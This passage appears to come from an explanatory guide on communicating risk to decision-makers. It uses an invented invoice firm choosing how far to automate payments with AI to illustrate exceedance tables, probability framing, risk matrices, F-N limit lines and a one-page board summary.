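| $0.7 million | 100% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| $2.5 million | 0% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| $5 million | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| $10 million | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| $25 million | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

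Full automation is by far the least likely to lose more than $450,000, but it is the only arrangement that can lose more than $10 million. A board that knows how much the firm could afford to lose can compare the arrangements in the row nearest that amount.

The full curve also shows the expected loss, which equals the area under it. Under full automation, the chance of losing at least a given amount is 100% up to $0.4 million, then 2% for the next $20 million. Each of these two parts adds $0.4 million to the area, for a total of $0.8 million.

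An exceedance table can also show a danger that the three-row table leaves out. In the earlier example where one fault in ten lasts 55 days and the rest last five, the three-row table would still show an average bad year of $20.4 million under full automation. The exceedance table would show a 0.2% yearly chance of losing more than $100 million.

The analyst should say whether the curve counts the year's total losses or only the largest single event. Verisk's software produces both. The invoice firm needs the yearly total to see whether it can pay its bills, but the single-event curve would be more useful for choosing an insurance policy that covers one fault. That curve would leave out nearly all routine errors, since each costs only $500.

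### Making small probabilities easier to read

A 2% yearly chance of a fault adds up to an 18% chance of at least one fault over ten years. The yearly figure can sound too small to plan for, and people often prepare too little for rare disasters. Seeing the chance over a longer period can make them more willing to pay for protection.

An analyst could misuse this by choosing the period that gives the most alarming number. Over 35 years, for example, the chance of a fault is just over 50%. The period should match how long the decision is likely to last, such as the term of a software contract, and the savings should cover the same period. Over ten years without a fault, full automation would cost $2 million less than the partly autonomous arrangement, but each fault would cost $12.8 million more.

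The way an analyst writes the chance also matters. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues explain in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021) that more people mistake the smaller of two risks for the larger when both are written as "1 in X" than when both have the same denominator. The invoice firm's low, middle and high estimates for the yearly chance of a fault are 1 in 250, 1 in 50 and 1 in 12.5, which are much easier to compare when written as 4, 20 and 80 in 1,000.

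A picture can also help, especially for people who find numbers difficult, although experiments haven't found a benefit in every case. The firm could draw 1,000 squares, one for each possible year, and colour 20 of them to mark the bad years. The drawing would show how often a bad year happens but not how much it costs, so the firm would have to write the loss next to it.

There is less evidence about how to show uncertainty. Sutherland and colleagues gave likelihoods as ranges, such as 5 to 25 in 500, but didn't test whether people understand a range better or worse than a single number. The invoice firm should probably show its range anyway, because "2%" alone would make its estimate of the chance of a fault look much more precise than it is.

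### Risk matrices

Many organisations would present these risks in a *risk matrix*, a table with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell has a rating, usually shown by a colour. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* suggests using one for screening, to decide which problems to treat first. Risk matrices are popular in the oil industry too. *Risk management*, an article on their use there, reports that a search for the term in a library of petroleum engineering papers returned 527 results.

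In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) raised four objections. Matrices often give very different risks the same rating, and a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. They can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Their categories are too crude for deciding how much to spend on each safeguard. They also depend on subjective choices, so two assessors can rate the same risks in opposite orders.

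The invoice firm would face all of these problems. If one severity category covered losses from $1 million to $10 million, the faults in the human-only, AI-assisted and partly autonomous arrangements would fall in the same cell, although the partly autonomous fault costs 7.2 times as much as the human-only one. The choice of row would also be uncertain. Sutherland and colleagues used the likelihood categories of Britain's National Risk Register, which include 0.2–1%, 1–5% and 5–25%. The firm's range of 0.4% to 8% overlaps all three, so an assessor could defend any of them.

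Cox's second objection applies mainly when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Suppose both axes run from 0 to 1 with a division at 0.5, and frequency is always 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low on both axes, so the matrix rates it low overall. Its risk, frequency times severity, is 0.14. A hazard with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 gets a medium rating because it is frequent, but its risk is only 0.065. For hazards like these, choosing priorities at random would work better than using the matrix.

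Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires. The matrix's "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk, but the matrix didn't rank any of the real infections in the wrong order. Ranking mistakes appeared only after the researchers added invented infections that fitted the pattern in the data. They would still use matrices to inform decisions, but not to make them. That seems reasonable for screening a long list, but the invoice firm has only four options and a dollar figure for each.

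It also fits the pattern Cox warned about, with frequent, cheap routine errors and rare, expensive faults. Under full automation, routine errors and the fault each cost an average of $400,000 a year. A single routine error would rate as trivial in a matrix, which has no way to add up 800 of them. The international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote acknowledges this limitation.

Sutherland and colleagues tested how well people read matrices in two randomised online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. Participants answered 18 questions comparing flood risks, on scales where each level was five times the one below. In the first experiment, people with a standard matrix got an average of 7.6 right and people who read a short text instead got 7.2, but the difference was not statistically significant.

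In the second experiment, simply labelling the levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4. The improvement remained after the researchers excluded questions that people could answer just by reading the labels. Making the cells larger towards the severe end helped much less. Even with the better labels, people got more than two-fifths of the answers wrong, though a finance director might score higher than a member of the public.

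Colours can distort decisions too. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group behind these experiments, found that people preferred changes that moved a risk into a cell of a different colour, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to do this. If the invoice firm coloured losses above $5 million red, cutting a loss from $5.1 million to $4.9 million would turn the cell amber, but cutting one from $20 million to $10 million would leave it red.

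### Frequency-consequence curves

Safety engineers use a version of the exceedance curve, called a *frequency-consequence curve* or F-N curve, to show how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. Regulators can compare the curve with limit lines. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* describes a form with two lines, which separate intolerable risks, broadly acceptable risks, and risks in between that an operator must reduce as far as is reasonably practicable. According to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, such charts are the most widely used criteria among authorities that explicitly consider risk in dam safety decisions.

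TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, gives a formula for a limit line. With money in place of deaths, it is:

P(loss > x) ≤ C ÷ x^α

C sets how high the line is, and α sets how steeply it falls. If α is 1, a loss ten times as large must be ten times as rare. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* shows that frequency times size is then the same at every point on the line. If α is 2, a loss ten times as large must be 100 times as rare, so the limit on disasters is much stricter.

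The table applies both slopes to the invoice firm's fault, with x in millions of dollars and an invented value of 0.2 for C.

| Invented example | Loss from the fault | Its yearly chance | Highest chance allowed, α = 1 | Highest chance allowed, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | $1m | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| AI-assisted | $2m | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Partly autonomous | $7.2m | 2% | 2.8% | 0.39% |
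| Fully automated | $20m | 2% | 1% | 0.05% |

Full automation fails with either limit line, but the partly autonomous arrangement passes with the less steep one. To pass with the steeper one, it would have to make faults about five times rarer or reduce the loss to about $3.2 million, which means noticing the fault in a little over four days. A board should therefore be told that, by adopting a limit line, it is choosing how averse to be to large losses.

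Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that these lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. In an invented example using the gentler line, a system with a 2% chance of losing $11 million fails because the line allows only 1.8%. Another system has a 5% chance of losing $2 million, a 3% chance of losing $4 million and a 2% chance of losing $10 million. It passes at every point, although its average loss is $420,000 a year, compared with $220,000 for the first. Evans and Verlander would instead choose whatever minimises the average harm. A firm can do that and still be cautious if it counts a large loss as more than proportionally harmful, but it then has to decide how much more.

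F-N charts are also hard to read because both axes normally use logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the value. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of professional ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with two logarithmic axes, compared with 93% for graphs with ordinary axes. An analyst may need such a chart to study losses of very different sizes, but the exceedance table is better for a board.

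### A one-page summary

The board also needs to know what it could change. The table compares ways to change the partly autonomous arrangement but omits their costs.

| Invented example, partly autonomous | Loss in a bad year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $7.7 million | $644,000 |
| Half as many routine errors | $7.45 million | $394,000 |
| Faults five times rarer | $7.7 million | $529,000 |
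| Fault noticed in 2 days instead of 10 | $1.94 million | $529,000 |
| $20,000 daily cap on payments to unfamiliar accounts | $0.7 million | $504,000 |

As with full automation, halving routine errors barely reduces the loss in a bad year, though here it reduces the average loss the most. Making faults five times rarer reduces the average loss as much as detecting them five times sooner, but only faster detection reduces the loss in a bad year. When Sutherland and colleagues offered people a similar choice about flooding, about 55% of answers favoured reducing the damage and 45% favoured reducing its likelihood. Because preferences differ, the summary should show both effects.

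A page for the invoice firm's board might look like this:

| Item | Proposal: let AI pay the 360 smallest invoices each day |
|---|---|
| Period | One year, unless stated otherwise |
| Ordinary year | $0.5 million in losses |
| Average | $644,000 in losses, or $794,000 with processing |
| Bad year | $7.7 million in losses; could be $4.1 million to $14.9 million |
| Chance of a bad year | 20 in 1,000; could be 4 to 80 in 1,000 |
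| Chance of at least one in ten years | About 180 in 1,000; could be 40 to 570 in 1,000 |
| Main alternative | People approve every payment: costs $246,000 a year more on average, loses $2.6 million in a bad year |
| Assumptions | Staff notice a fault after ten working days; the bank recovers nothing; the 40 largest invoices are unaffected; faults are independent from year to year |
| Who bears the loss | The firm, then its creditors if it cannot pay; suppliers wait for their money, and the figures leave out the harm to them |
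| Change that cuts the bad year most | A $20,000 daily cap on payments to unfamiliar accounts: $0.7 million instead of $7.7 million |
| What that change would miss | Faults that send money to familiar accounts, such as paying a supplier twice |

The alternative needs its own page, with its assumptions examined just as closely. Its $2.6 million figure for a bad year depends on approvers noticing the fault within a day, so the firm should test that with a few drills before the board meets.
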